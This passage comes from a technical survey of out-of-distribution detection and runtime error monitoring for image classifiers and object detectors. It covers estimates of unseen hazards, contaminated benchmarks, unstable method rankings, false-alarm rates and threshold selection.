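### Where the counts fail

Both calculations assume that future hours come from the same distribution as the test hours. If the car was tested in summer and 10% of winter hours have snow, the chance that a winter hour contains an unseen type is at least 10%, which is 25 times the estimate in the example. *NOVA* (2026), a study of AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, makes the same point about generated data, where the Good–Turing estimate measures only what the current generator has yet to produce. When a language model that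 invents outliers begins to repeat itself, there may still be kinds of outlier in the world that it has not produced.

The hours also have to be independent, and consecutive hours on the road are not. If each of the 40 unusual situations had lasted two hours, each type would have been counted twice, and the estimate would have dropped from 0.4% to zero even though the car had seen nothing more. Counting separate events instead of hours avoids this mistake.

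Suppose there are 1,000 different hazards, each with a probability of one in a million per hour. Together they occur about once in 1,000 hours. A test of 10,000 hours will meet about ten of them, nearly all only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next hour brings a new hazard is therefore about 10/10,000, or 0.1%, which is close to the true value of 0.099%. But if the engineers fix all ten, 990 remain, and the total risk falls by only 1%. The engineers cannot tell from the estimate what the other 990 are.

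*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) stresses that results of this kind concern the total probability of all unseen events, not that of any single one. The rule of three also works for a single hazard, but after 10,000 hours it gives an upper limit 300 times the actual rate of each hazard in this example. If just one of these hazards would kill many people, it has a 99% chance of not occurring during the test.

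The harm from unseen situations is also hard to estimate. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) propose weighting each poorly covered situation by its consequences. This works for situations that have occurred a few times, but nobody can assign a weight to a type that has never been seen. The system's failure rate on unseen types is also unknown. If such types arise in 0.4% of driving hours, the figure given earlier, a car that fails in half of them will fail because of them about once in 500 hours, while a car that fails in 1% of them will do so about once in 25,000 hours.

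The estimate depends on which situations someone decides to count as the same type. It is zero if every hour counts as "driving" and 100% if the descriptions are so detailed that no two hours match.

Pal and colleagues use data from motion sensors worn by two people to show how quickly coverage can change as examples are sorted into finer types. Sorting 1,533 short recordings by activity gave 14 types. Adding the tilt of the sensor made 44, and adding the intensity of movement made 78, leaving fewer examples per type. With an even finer division, they report that about 95% of the probability belonged to types with fewer than five examples. They found the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis.

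Pal and colleagues present their method as a Good–Turing framework, but their 95% figures are not Good–Turing estimates because the method uses observed frequencies as probabilities. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains that this leaves no probability for anything unobserved. The 95% therefore describes types that occurred one to four times in the data. It suggests that the data were divided into such narrow types that few examples fell into each, and broader types would have given a lower figure.

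A new type is counted only if a person or a system recognises it as new. If a classifier sorts the record and confidently files the white dog under "cat", f₁ does not change. If it had misfiled half of the 40 unusual types in this way, the estimate would have been 0.2% instead of 0.4%. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the tests covered most of what happens on the road or that the system is bad at recognising what it hasn't seen.

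The rule of three is more reliable here for collisions, which are hard to overlook, than for dangerous behaviour that happens to do no damage, such as running a red light at an empty junction.

Besides tests before release, the ISO standard requires developers to monitor cars in use, which according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) includes checking whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate. Monitoring deals with changing conditions better than any calculation made in advance, and it covers far more hours of driving. Recognizing the relevant events is still a problem. Reichenbächer and colleagues give examples of what an on-board recorder could capture, such as an emergency reaction by the system or a driver who unexpectedly takes over. Neither trigger will record a case where the car confidently misreads a situation, the driver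 doesn't notice and nothing happens.

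## What benchmark scores show and what they miss

Monitoring can begin only after release. Before that, developers have to choose a detector, and benchmark scores are often the main evidence they have. Suppose a company sorts almonds by camera and wants to catch stray stones and glass. It picks the detector with the highest AUROC on ImageNet. That choice makes sense only if four premises hold:

1. The benchmark's OOD images really are OOD, and the network hasn't seen them before.
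2. They represent the OOD inputs that the deployed system will receive.
3. The ranking of methods stays roughly the same on other data and other networks.
4. The metric reflects how people will use the detector.

Each premise has failed in published tests, though some have failed much worse than others.

### Test images that are not OOD

Photographs that contain none of ImageNet-1K's classes are hard to find. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) describes two kinds of contamination in the OOD test sets usually used with ImageNet-1K. Some supposedly new classes overlap with ImageNet's own, as "hayfield" does with "hay". Other classes are new, but some of their photographs also show an object from an ImageNet class, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports that researchers found ID objects in more than half the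 images in some widely used test sets.

Contamination makes good detectors look bad. Suppose half of the OOD test images actually show ID classes and look like any other ID images. A perfect detector ranks the real OOD images correctly every time and the others correctly half the time, so its measured AUROC is 75%. With a contaminated share c and a true AUROC of A, the measured value is

(1 − c)A + c/2

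Under this formula, the differences between detectors shrink but their order stays the same. Real contamination can also change the order. For example, a tiny aeroplane in a large sky is an unusual picture of an aeroplane. If a detector flags it, the benchmark counts that as a correct detection, even if the classifier would have labelled the image correctly.

The researchers who found the contamination also built a replacement, NINCO, from images they checked by hand. Krumpl and colleagues consider it cleaner but small, with 5,879 images from 64 classes. ImageNet-OOD is larger, with 31,807 images from 637 classes, but Li and colleagues found that it favours networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of its images. The same objection applies to the larger of the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5, because its 49,000 images also come from ImageNet-21K.

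Test images can leak into a method in other ways. Zhang and colleagues point out that in the first version of OpenOOD, the OOD training and test examples shared categories, which turned detection into ordinary classification. Some researchers have also tuned their methods on the same OOD images they used for testing. Some older test sets contain obvious image artefacts, so a detector can do well on them without recognising any new class.

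Krumpl and colleagues built ICONIC-444 to avoid these problems. A prototype of an industrial sorting machine photographed small objects as they fell past a blue background, producing 3.1 million images in 444 classes. The team handled one class at a time, cleaned the machine after every run and photographed each object only once. They defined four classification tasks, ranging from seven almond-related classes to 324 food classes. The near-OOD images show other foods, and the far-OOD images show non-food items such as glass and stones. An "extreme" group contains photographs from public collections such as ImageNet.

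They tested 22 detectors, none of which retrains the network. The table shows results for the MSP baseline and the best detector, Gram, which checks a network's intermediate layers for abnormal patterns. The figures are averages over four tasks and two types of network.

| Detector | OOD group | AUROC | Misses at 5% false alarms | Misses at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram | Near | 88.1% | 35.7% | 54.6% |
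| Gram | Far | 94.0% | 19.8% | 36.9% |
| Gram | Extreme | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MSP | Near | 79.9% | 68.8% | 87.8% |
| MSP | Far | 85.9% | 60.7% | 82.5% |
| MSP | Extreme | 81.0% | 57.2% | 75.8% |

With a 5% false alarm rate, the MSP accepted more than half of the photographs from public collections as nuts, grain or other food. Gram did far better, but on the almond task with one of the networks it still missed 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts. Detectors score badly even on carefully separated classes, so contamination can't be the main reason for their poor scores.

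Balachandran found a different mistake while testing a detector on scanned documents. Its AUROC was 33%, far worse than guessing. The "OOD" class was memos, but the network had trained on memos, and they were also among the ID examples that defined normal for the detector. The detector correctly rated memos as normal, and the benchmark counted this as an error. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the networks, the AUROC rose to 91%. An earlier audit of his had reported the poor result without finding this cause.

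He used the episode to design a test for such leaks. A network learns to separate the classes it trains on, so a linear classifier given the correct labels can tell a leaked class from the other ID classes almost perfectly. An ordinary detector can't, because that class is among its normal examples. The test raises a warning if the linear classifier's AUROC is at least 95% while the better of two standard detectors stays below 65%. In a controlled trial, it caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and gave one false warning in 32 clean settings.

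Balachandran then applied it to 24 standard pairs of a trained network and an OOD dataset. It gave a warning for one pair, a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as OOD data. He concludes that this pair is hard rather than leaked, because CIFAR-100's narrow classes cover much of what CIFAR-10's broad ones contain. He found no leak of this kind in the standard pairs, but he didn't test any datasets on the scale of ImageNet.

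It also doesn't cover other kinds of contamination. For example, STL-10 was used as OOD data for CIFAR-10, although it shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes and is therefore mostly ID under the new-label definition.

### Test images and later inputs

Even a clean test set covers only a few of the OOD inputs that a system might receive. Results for outlier exposure show how much this can matter. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* compares methods on small and large benchmarks. Outlier exposure looks close to solving the problem for a CIFAR-10 network with the MSP as its score, where it raised the average AUROC over six OOD datasets from 93.4% to 98.6%.

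Results differed on the larger benchmarks, where whole classes were held back as OOD inputs and the largest logit was the score. For networks that recognise types of aircraft, the AUROC on the harder unfamiliar types was 82.6% with ordinary training and 66.6% with outlier exposure on YFCC15M, a large collection of varied photographs. For ImageNet's harder new classes, the AUROC was 75.1% with ordinary training, 75.6% with outlier exposure on photographs of places, and 72.6% with outlier exposure on YFCC15M.

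The difference seems to come from the choice of outliers. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 300,000 random images as training outliers, and these happened to resemble the test sets. In the network's features, the nearest neighbours of OOD test images were among these outliers, which was not consistently the case on the large benchmarks. Across datasets, the AUROC fell as the distance between the training outliers and the test outliers grew. The 98.6% is therefore a fair estimate for OOD inputs that resemble the chosen outliers, and probably too high for others.

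Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern even though they kept the training and testing categories separate. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure had a near-OOD AUROC of 88.3%, while no other method exceeded 81.1%. Its training outliers were similar in style to one of the two near-OOD test sets. On far-OOD images, outlier exposure reached only 81.4%, compared with 88.4% for a method that used no outliers.

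An average over several test sets can also hide large differences. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber et al., 2026) examines a language model that summarises BBC news articles. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID articles, the Mahalanobis score missed 92% of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail but only 0.2% of texts from Samsum, a collection of chat conversations. Its average miss rate over four datasets was 40%, but it would be almost useless to a user whose OOD inputs are mostly articles from other news outlets. The paper's own detector lowers the average to 4.7%, but it misses 70% of OOD inputs when the task is translating English into French.

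The benchmark's ID images have to represent later inputs too. In the standard test, they come from the same source as the training data, but a deployed system will also receive blurred, badly lit or stylised pictures of familiar classes. Zhang and colleagues added such images to the ID side of the ImageNet test. The near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 percentage points for most detectors, and from 76.0% to 60.8% for the MSP. The detectors were reacting to changes in appearance as well as to new classes. This might be acceptable to someone who wants alarms for both kinds of shift, but the original test would then be measuring the wrong thing.

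There is some evidence that results on one benchmark carry over to others. On ImageNet, methods that do better on far-OOD images also tend to do better on near-OOD images, although progress on near-OOD images has been slower. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* found that the energy score and the largest logit were among the more reliable scores on both small and large benchmarks. But all these tests used photographs and similar kinds of network, so it is unclear how well the results would carry over to a deployed system such as an almond sorter.

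### Unstable rankings

A developer may not need an accurate estimate of the miss rate if the benchmark shows which method is best. The table compares the near-OOD AUROC of three methods on three benchmarks. KNN is a nearest-neighbour detector that uses the network's features, and ASH removes most of a late layer's activations before computing a score.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K | ICONIC-444 |
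|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 90.6% | 71.1% | 84.3% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.2% | 78.9% |
| Gram | 58.7% | 61.7% | 88.1% |

Each method beats the others on one benchmark. (ASH's ICONIC-444 score is from the better of two versions.) The almond company would have chosen ASH and rejected Gram if it had relied on ImageNet scores, where Gram ranked 16th of the 19 comparable methods. Random variation between training runs can't explain the changes in ranking, since repeated runs on CIFAR-10 changed KNN's result by only about 0.2 points and ASH's by about one.

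Zhang and colleagues changed the network as well as the dataset, using a small network for CIFAR-10 and a larger one for ImageNet. They also found that ASH performed much worse when they replaced the ImageNet network with a transformer, a different type of architecture. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that uniform industrial images produce tidier features, which favour feature-based methods. Researchers often develop methods such as ASH on ImageNet, so its more varied images may favour those methods.

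In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) looked for patterns in these changes. They tested 22 scores on networks of two architectures, trained on four image datasets with several methods. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distances in CLIP's features rather than by hand. They then used statistical tests to find all the scores indistinguishable from the best one.

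The best-performing scores varied with both the network and the shift. For convolutional networks, the traditional architecture for images, the energy score and the largest logit performed best on near-OOD data, while scores based on the geometry of the features performed best on more distant data. For transformers, most of the best scores measured how badly a simplified model of the training features reconstructs a new input. On medical benchmarks, still other scores have performed best.

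If these changes follow a pattern, a developer could predict which score will suit a new network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a predictor on eight measurements of a network's training features, such as how tightly each class clusters. They trained it on one convolutional architecture and used it to shortlist about eight scores for each network of another, without any OOD data for the new network. The gap between the best shortlisted score and the best of all 22 was 55% smaller on near-OOD data and 80% smaller on far-OOD data than the gap left by always using the single strongest score.

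Part of this gain comes from having eight candidates instead of one. On near-OOD data, the shortfall was 2.08 for the single score, 1.46 for a random shortlist of the same size and 0.93 for the predicted shortlist. The developer still has to choose one score from the shortlist, which is hard without OOD data. On ImageNet networks and transformers, random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the method works well only between closely related convolutional networks.

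Even 100 datasets may be too few to establish a stable ranking of anomaly detectors. In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) compared seven classical detectors, usually on 100 datasets chosen at random from a pool of 690. They varied the choice of datasets, the metric, the detectors' settings and the random seeds. Five of the seven detectors each came first in more than 10% of these comparisons.

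That makes it easy to find a favourable result. A method that comes first in 10% of comparisons has a 57% chance of coming first at least once in eight comparisons chosen at random. If researchers try several set-ups and publish the one that favours their method, this distorts the literature even when nobody cheats.

The average ranks of the best and worst methods differed by only 1.51 places, while a typical method's rank varied by about 0.34 places between comparisons. Most of this variation came from the choice of datasets and the methods' settings, and very little came from random seeds. Klüttermann and colleagues recommend using at least 200 datasets, whereas OpenOOD v1.5 has six OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet-1K.

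The figure of 200 may not apply to image classifiers, because the study covered only simple, fast methods. Fewer datasets would also be enough if the gaps between methods were larger. But on ImageNet's near-OOD images, the best scoring method that Zhang and colleagues applied to an ordinarily trained network beat the MSP by only 2.2 points, and two test sets may be too few to confirm such a small lead.

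### False alarms when OOD inputs are rare

A detector that flags 95% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs would do very well on most benchmarks. Suppose it is deployed in a system where 1 in 1,000 inputs is OOD. Out of a million inputs, it would flag 950 of the 1,000 OOD inputs and 49,950 of the 999,000 ID inputs. Only 950 of its 50,900 alarms, or about 1.9%, would be correct.

With a base rate b, power w and false-alarm rate f, the general formula is

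share of alarms that are right = bw / (bw + (1 − b)f)

A car's camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. At the same rates, the detector would raise about 5,400 false alarms and 103 correct ones in that hour. The car could ignore any alarm that lasts only a few images, but the benefit would be limited. Consecutive images look alike, so false alarms would come in runs, and whatever triggers one may stay in view for several seconds.

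Fifty-three false alarms for each correct one might be acceptable if a person only has to glance at a picture each time, but not if the car brakes.

This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks because OOD images are so common in them. The ImageNet test has 45,000 ID images, and one of its OOD sets alone has 49,000. With that mix, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Of the metrics Zhang and colleagues report, only the area under the precision-recall curve depends on the base rate, and it reflects the benchmark's base rate, not a real system's.

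A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more OOD inputs. If 1 in 1,000 inputs were OOD and the detector could keep its 95% power at a false-alarm rate of 1%, 8.7% of its alarms would be right. For about half of them to be right, it would need a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.1%. Gram, which had an AUROC of 94% on ICONIC-444's far-OOD images, detected 80% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5% but only 63% at 1%. At the same base rate of 1 in 1,000, only 5.9% of its alarms would be right at the stricter setting.

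AUROC barely reflects this because most of the false-alarm rates it averages over are too high to use in practice. Rates below 1% make up a hundredth of the range, so they can add at most one percentage point to the score.

That is how Hennhöfer and Preisach's two simulated scores could have the same AUROC but very different power. Image detectors can differ in the same way. On ICONIC-444's near-OOD images, the OpenMax method had a higher AUROC than KNN (86.5% versus 84.3%). At a 5% false-alarm rate, both missed about 44% of OOD images, but at 1%, OpenMax missed 80% and KNN missed 66%.

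Krumpl and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the miss rate at 1% false alarms, since a food company can't throw away 5% of its good products. Measuring this rate requires many ID test images. With 9,000, as in the CIFAR-10 test, the threshold for 1% false alarms depends on the 90 most abnormal images, and a threshold for 0.1% would depend on just nine. ICONIC-444 has more than 100,000 ID test images for one of its tasks but only about 2,700 for the almond task.

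The choice of metric matters less when the aim is only to rank methods. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier repeated their comparison using a single threshold instead of an average over thresholds, and the original winner stayed in the leading group in 83% of cases. Klüttermann and colleagues found that switching between two common metrics changed the rankings much less than switching datasets. But the top-ranked detector can still raise too many false alarms to be usable.

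### Choosing a threshold for an unknown threat

A deployed system also needs a threshold. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how well developers can set one without knowing which threats the system will face. They combined three image datasets, two networks and four scores, including the MSP, energy and Mahalanobis scores, to make 24 detectors. They tested each detector on nine threats: three kinds of new class, three changes in appearance (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three kinds of adversarial attack, which are small image changes designed to cause errors. The detectors had to reject wrong predictions rather than OOD inputs as such.

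For each threat, the team chose the threshold using one of four sets of data:

- ID images only
- ID images and examples of the threat itself
- ID images and examples of the other eight threats
- ID images and examples of all nine threats

The threshold was the one that best balanced rejecting wrong predictions and accepting correct ones. One of the two measures of balance was the geometric mean of the two rates. A detector that rejects 60% of wrong predictions and accepts 95% of correct ones scores √(0.60 × 0.95), or about 0.75. A detector that rejects everything scores 0 because it accepts no correct predictions.

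Knowing the threat gave the best thresholds. Using examples of the other eight threats instead did not work as well, and adding examples of the real threat to that set made no significant difference. Dang and colleagues explain that scores differ greatly between threats, so a threshold chosen for all of them together may not suit any of them well. For developers who don't know the threat, they recommend using only ID images, with the geometric mean as the measure. Their statistical tests compare ranks, so they show which approach works better more clearly than how much better.

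The team in this study could set the threshold on ID images because classifiers also make mistakes on them, and those mistakes served as examples of what to reject. A developer who wants to catch new classes has no such examples in the ID data and can only set the threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate, which may change if the ID data drift.

Benchmarks usually avoid this difficulty by using threshold-free metrics, which credit a method for separating the two groups whether or not anyone could have found the right cut-off in advance. Zhang and colleagues tune the methods' other settings on separate OOD images whose categories don't appear in the test. But for ImageNet, these images come from the same collection as one of the test sets, so the tuning still uses some information about the test data.

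### What benchmarks are good for

Without a shared benchmark, researchers each choose their own tests. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the experiments in more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of datasets, which made the results hard to compare. For their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, they ran about 40 methods on common datasets, used the same networks for all methods that work on an already trained classifier, and trained most of the smaller networks three times. Other researchers can repeat the experiments with the published code and add new methods to a public leaderboard.

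This kind of control lets researchers trace an improvement to its cause. For example, ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet rose from 78.2% with an ordinarily trained network to 82.2% with one trained on artificially varied images. The MSP gained only 1.5 points from the same change. Comparing results from two papers that used different networks and test sets could not have shown that this training works well with ASH.

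Benchmarks are also better for finding weak methods than for identifying the best one. RankFeat, a published method, had an AUROC of 51% on ImageNet's near-OOD images and averaged 44% on ICONIC-444, when guessing would give 50%. Klüttermann and colleagues compared seven methods. One came first in only one of 1,016 comparisons and another never came first, so choosing favourable tests can't make every method look best. After Balachandran corrected his test, his own detector did no better than the plain Mahalanobis score, and he presents it only as how he found the leak.

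A poor score can still result from a flaw in the benchmark, as the 33% for memos did. But if a detector misses most of the cigarette butts among almonds in a clean laboratory test, a food company can reject it without knowing whether the test represents every future contaminant. If the detector scored well on the same test, the company would still have to measure false alarms on its own products, estimate how often foreign objects turn up, and test the detector on as many of them as it could collect.

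## Detecting novel inputs and detecting wrong predictions

Most OOD benchmarks credit a detector for flagging an OOD input even if the classifier would have labelled it correctly. Guérin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test for safety, because the harm comes from wrong predictions. They propose out-of-model-scope detection instead. A model's scope is the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and a perfect monitor flags every input outside that set and nothing else. A second network trained on the same data makes different mistakes, so its perfect monitor would be different too.

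This changes how researchers grade a detector, not how the detector works. The MSP or the Mahalanobis score can serve either purpose.

### Errors that a perfect OOD detector accepts

An input can be ID or OOD, and the prediction on it can be right or wrong:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ID input | An ordinary photo of a dog, labelled "dog" | An ordinary photo of a dog, labelled "cat" |
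| OOD input | A very bright photo of a dog, labelled "dog" | An aeroplane, labelled "cat" |

An OOD detector and an error monitor should both flag the aeroplane and accept the ordinary dog labelled "dog". They differ on the other two pictures. An OOD detector should accept the ordinary dog labelled "cat", which reduces safety because the error goes through. It should flag the bright dog, which reduces availability because the system loses a correct answer.

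Suppose the classifier receives 900 ID pictures and 100 OOD pictures, and the OOD detector is perfect.

| | Right | Wrong | Detector's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 855 | 45 | Accepts all 900 |
| OOD | 40 | 60 | Flags all 100 |

The detector's AUROC is 100%, but it catches only 60 of the 105 errors (57%), and 40 of its 100 alarms reject a correct label. Accuracy on the accepted pictures is 95%, compared with 89.5% without the detector. Even a perfect OOD detector cannot bring the error rate below the classifier's 5% on ID pictures.

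A perfect error monitor, which would flag exactly the 105 errors, is at least as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If every picture showed a cat or a dog, for example, the system could switch the label whenever the monitor raised an alarm and never be wrong. Real monitors can only estimate how likely each prediction is to be wrong.

### The 2023 experiment

Guérin and colleagues (2023) measured how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch on common datasets. They paired each of three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with nine OOD sets. The OOD sets covered new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks, the same three types of threat that Dang and colleagues later used. Testing the 27 pairings with two network architectures gave 54 scenarios.

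Researchers simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector by using the known in-distribution and OOD labels. When the OOD inputs came from new classes, the median share of the model's errors that the detector caught was below 93%. It did worse on altered images and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

Even the 93% depends on how common OOD images were in the tests. With new classes, the only errors that a perfect OOD detector misses are the classifier's errors on ID inputs. If b is the base rate and e is the classifier's error rate on ID inputs, then

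share of errors caught = b / (b + (1 − b)e)

The CIFAR-10 classifier in the brightness example misclassified 6.3% of unaltered images. At that rate, a perfect detector of new classes would catch 94% of the classifier's errors if half of all inputs came from new classes, but only 14% if 1% did, because most errors would then be on familiar inputs.

The team also compared six real monitors: the Mahalanobis score, the MSP, energy, the MSP and energy each combined with ReAct (which clips unusually large activations), and Outside-the-Box, which flags features that fall outside boxes drawn around the training features. Comparing the monitors on OOD inputs was not a reliable way to find the best one for catching errors. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out in this way on OOD inputs. The benefit of ReAct was also clearer when the team scored the monitors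 on errors. For monitors that needed a threshold, the team used the threshold that worked best on each test, which a developer could not find in advance.

Scoring monitors by prediction errors also suggests that developers should leave misclassified training images out when fitting them. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor fitted to all the training data treats those images as examples of safe inputs. Leaving out misclassified images raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that were right stayed at about 68%.

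### Why the rankings differ

*ImageNet-OOD* offers an explanation for the different rankings, based on nine detectors and 13 network architectures. Newer detectors had improved on earlier benchmarks mainly by accepting more misclassified ID images rather than catching more OOD images.

Suppose a test set has 100 ID images, 80 of which the classifier labels correctly, and 100 images from new classes. Detector A ranks the 80 correctly labelled images as the most normal, then the new-class images, then the 20 misclassified ID images. Detector B ranks all the ID images as equally normal and the new-class images below them.

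| Detector | AUROC, ID against OOD | AUROC, right against wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 92% |

B scores higher on the OOD benchmark because A is penalized for ranking the 20 misclassified images low. But A is better for catching errors, because it never ranks an error above a correct prediction. The MSP resembles A to some extent, since classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong. According to *ImageNet-OOD*, studies had consistently found by 2023 that no modern OOD detector beat the MSP at failure detection.

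In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues compared confidence scores from four research fields that all aimed to catch a classifier's failures but tested their methods separately. They also objected to using AUROC to measure how well a score separates right from wrong predictions, because some methods change the classifier. A method that makes the classifier worse can raise its AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect.

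They recommend the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate among accepted predictions over all confidence thresholds. Suppose four predictions, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Accepting the first one, two, three or all four gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the AURC is about 15%. If the wrong prediction had been the least confident, the AURC would have been about 6%. A more accurate classifier also lowers the AURC.

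A method that ranks errors less well can still have a better AURC if its classifier is more accurate. ConfidNet, which trains an extra part of the network to estimate confidence, ranked errors on CIFAR-100 better than an MSP averaged over 50 predictions with random parts of the network switched off. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and the averaged MSP had the lower AURC, 6.7% against 7.3% for ConfidNet.

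Jaeger and colleagues tested the scores on ordinary images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and new classes. Plain or averaged MSP was best or close to best on all of these except new classes. The table shows the AURC (lower is better) of two scores for one CIFAR-100 network.

| Score | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | New classes from TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 7.0% | 28.9% | 32.1% |
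| Largest logit | 8.8% | 31.2% | 27.0% |

The largest logit, a score from OOD research, did better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) only on the new classes, and even there the MSP did slightly better when the new images were house numbers.

Some earlier comparisons probably underrated the MSP because of rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, softmax rounded many of a transformer's confidence values up to exactly 1, so the MSP could not rank those predictions. On CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the MSP's AUROC for detecting wrong predictions from 85.9% to 94.9%.

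### Predicting when a detector misses people

A developer can also train a monitor on the model's past errors. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) did this for YOLOv8, an object detector that draws boxes around the things it finds in a picture. They labelled a picture unsafe if YOLOv8 missed anyone in it, and safe otherwise.

Their monitor compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a network trained on images without labels. It turns each set of features into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. Training on about 58,000 photographs made the angle small for safe images and large for unsafe ones. The monitor rejects images with a large angle.

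With the new monitor's threshold set to reject 5% of safe pictures, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the accepted pictures, compared with 64.3% without a monitor. Three standard OOD detectors raised this only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. Their AUROC for separating safe from unsafe pictures was at most 54%, compared with 93% for the new monitor.

The monitor removed pictures in which YOLOv8 was likely to miss someone. It did not make YOLOv8 better at finding people, and the system still needs a way to handle the removed pictures. Crowded scenes are probably overrepresented among them, because missing one person out of twenty is enough for a picture to count as unsafe.

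The comparison also favours the new monitor, because the OOD detectors had no examples of unsafe pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this and report two fairer comparisons. Simple networks trained on the same labels with DINO's features alone reached 69.1%. A version that used both sets of features but replaced the angle with a small trained network reached 83.7%. Most of the gain therefore comes from using both sets of features and training on labelled errors, and little from the angle.

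The advantage was much smaller on six unfamiliar kinds of picture, including cartoons, sketches, tattoos and bad weather. With the new monitor at the same threshold, YOLOv8 found an average of 34.2% of the people in accepted pictures, compared with 29.1% without a monitor and 32.8% with a nearest-neighbour OOD detector. OOD detectors did better than the monitor on sketches and handmade objects. The paper's conclusion also gives 85% for unfamiliar pictures, but its results table contradicts this.

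### Reasons to keep novelty as a target

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers don't need a substitute task when they can measure errors directly. This is true of labelled datasets, where researchers can compare the model's predictions with the right answers. But a hospital can't count a classifier's errors on a disease for which it has no labelled scans. Novelty detection is at least meant to cover such cases, although it depends on assumptions about what novel inputs look like.

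The two targets also coincide for new classes. Every prediction on an input from a new class is wrong, so a detector that flags the input has caught an error, whichever network made it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model should make no prediction on such inputs. Jaeger and colleagues test new classes separately and exclude misclassified ID images from that test, because including them would make it unclear what the test measures.

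Detecting novel inputs can also be useful before anything goes wrong. *ImageNet-OOD* lists collecting data and updating a model that keeps learning as reasons to look for new classes, besides preventing errors. A hospital might want to know when scans start arriving from a new machine, even if the first 50 diagnoses are correct, so that staff have time to check the machine before a mistake harms a patient.

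Some predictions are correct only by luck. If pictures are so badly damaged that a cat-versus-dog classifier can only guess, the classifier will still be right about half the time. Scoring a monitor on whether it catches wrong predictions rewards it for accepting the lucky guesses, though most users would want it to reject all such pictures. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) makes a related argument that a model should not try to generalise to covariate shifts that leave the list of labels unchanged but make the task ill-posed.

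Guérin seems to have softened his position. He co-authored *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), a study of aircraft landing that treats the two kinds of monitor as complementary.

### Do known errors predict unknown ones?

The remaining dispute is partly empirical and partly about values, namely whether a correct label on an unfamiliar image is good enough. The empirical question is how to predict whether a monitor will catch the errors that will matter most. If developers can't collect those errors, they need to know whether the monitor's record on known errors or its ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs is the better guide.

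A score based on errors is an average weighted by how common each kind of error is in the test. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of errors caused by blur but only 10% of errors on new classes. If blur causes 90% of the errors in the test and new classes cause the rest, the monitor catches 82% of them. If new classes cause 80% of the errors in deployment and blur causes the rest, the same monitor catches only 26%.

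The experiments suggest this is a practical problem. Jaeger and colleagues tested three methods designed to catch failures, but these lost their advantage on more complex datasets and under covariate shift. On photographs from wildlife cameras, ConfidNet's AURC was 14.3%, against 6.2% for the MSP. Novelty was a poor guide to errors on ordinary photographs and a better one on unfamiliar pictures. The nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC rose from 54% on the ordinary photographs to 69% on the unfamiliar ones. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor still did best on the unfamiliar pictures, but its AUROC fell from 93% to 80%.

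An error-based score therefore doesn't reliably predict performance on other kinds of error. OOD benchmarks have the same weakness because they test only inputs that someone has collected. Developers can learn more by reporting results separately for each kind of error and keeping some kinds out of training and tuning. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers had not systematically tested trained safety classifiers for language models on unfamiliar failures, and it recommends using OOD detection alongside these classifiers.

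### Generalising well and raising alarms

If a network learns to ignore blur so completely that a blurred image of a dog has the same features as a sharp one, no score computed from those features can detect the blur. Ignoring blur helps with classifying images and detecting new classes, but it also means the score can't warn anyone about a dirty lens.

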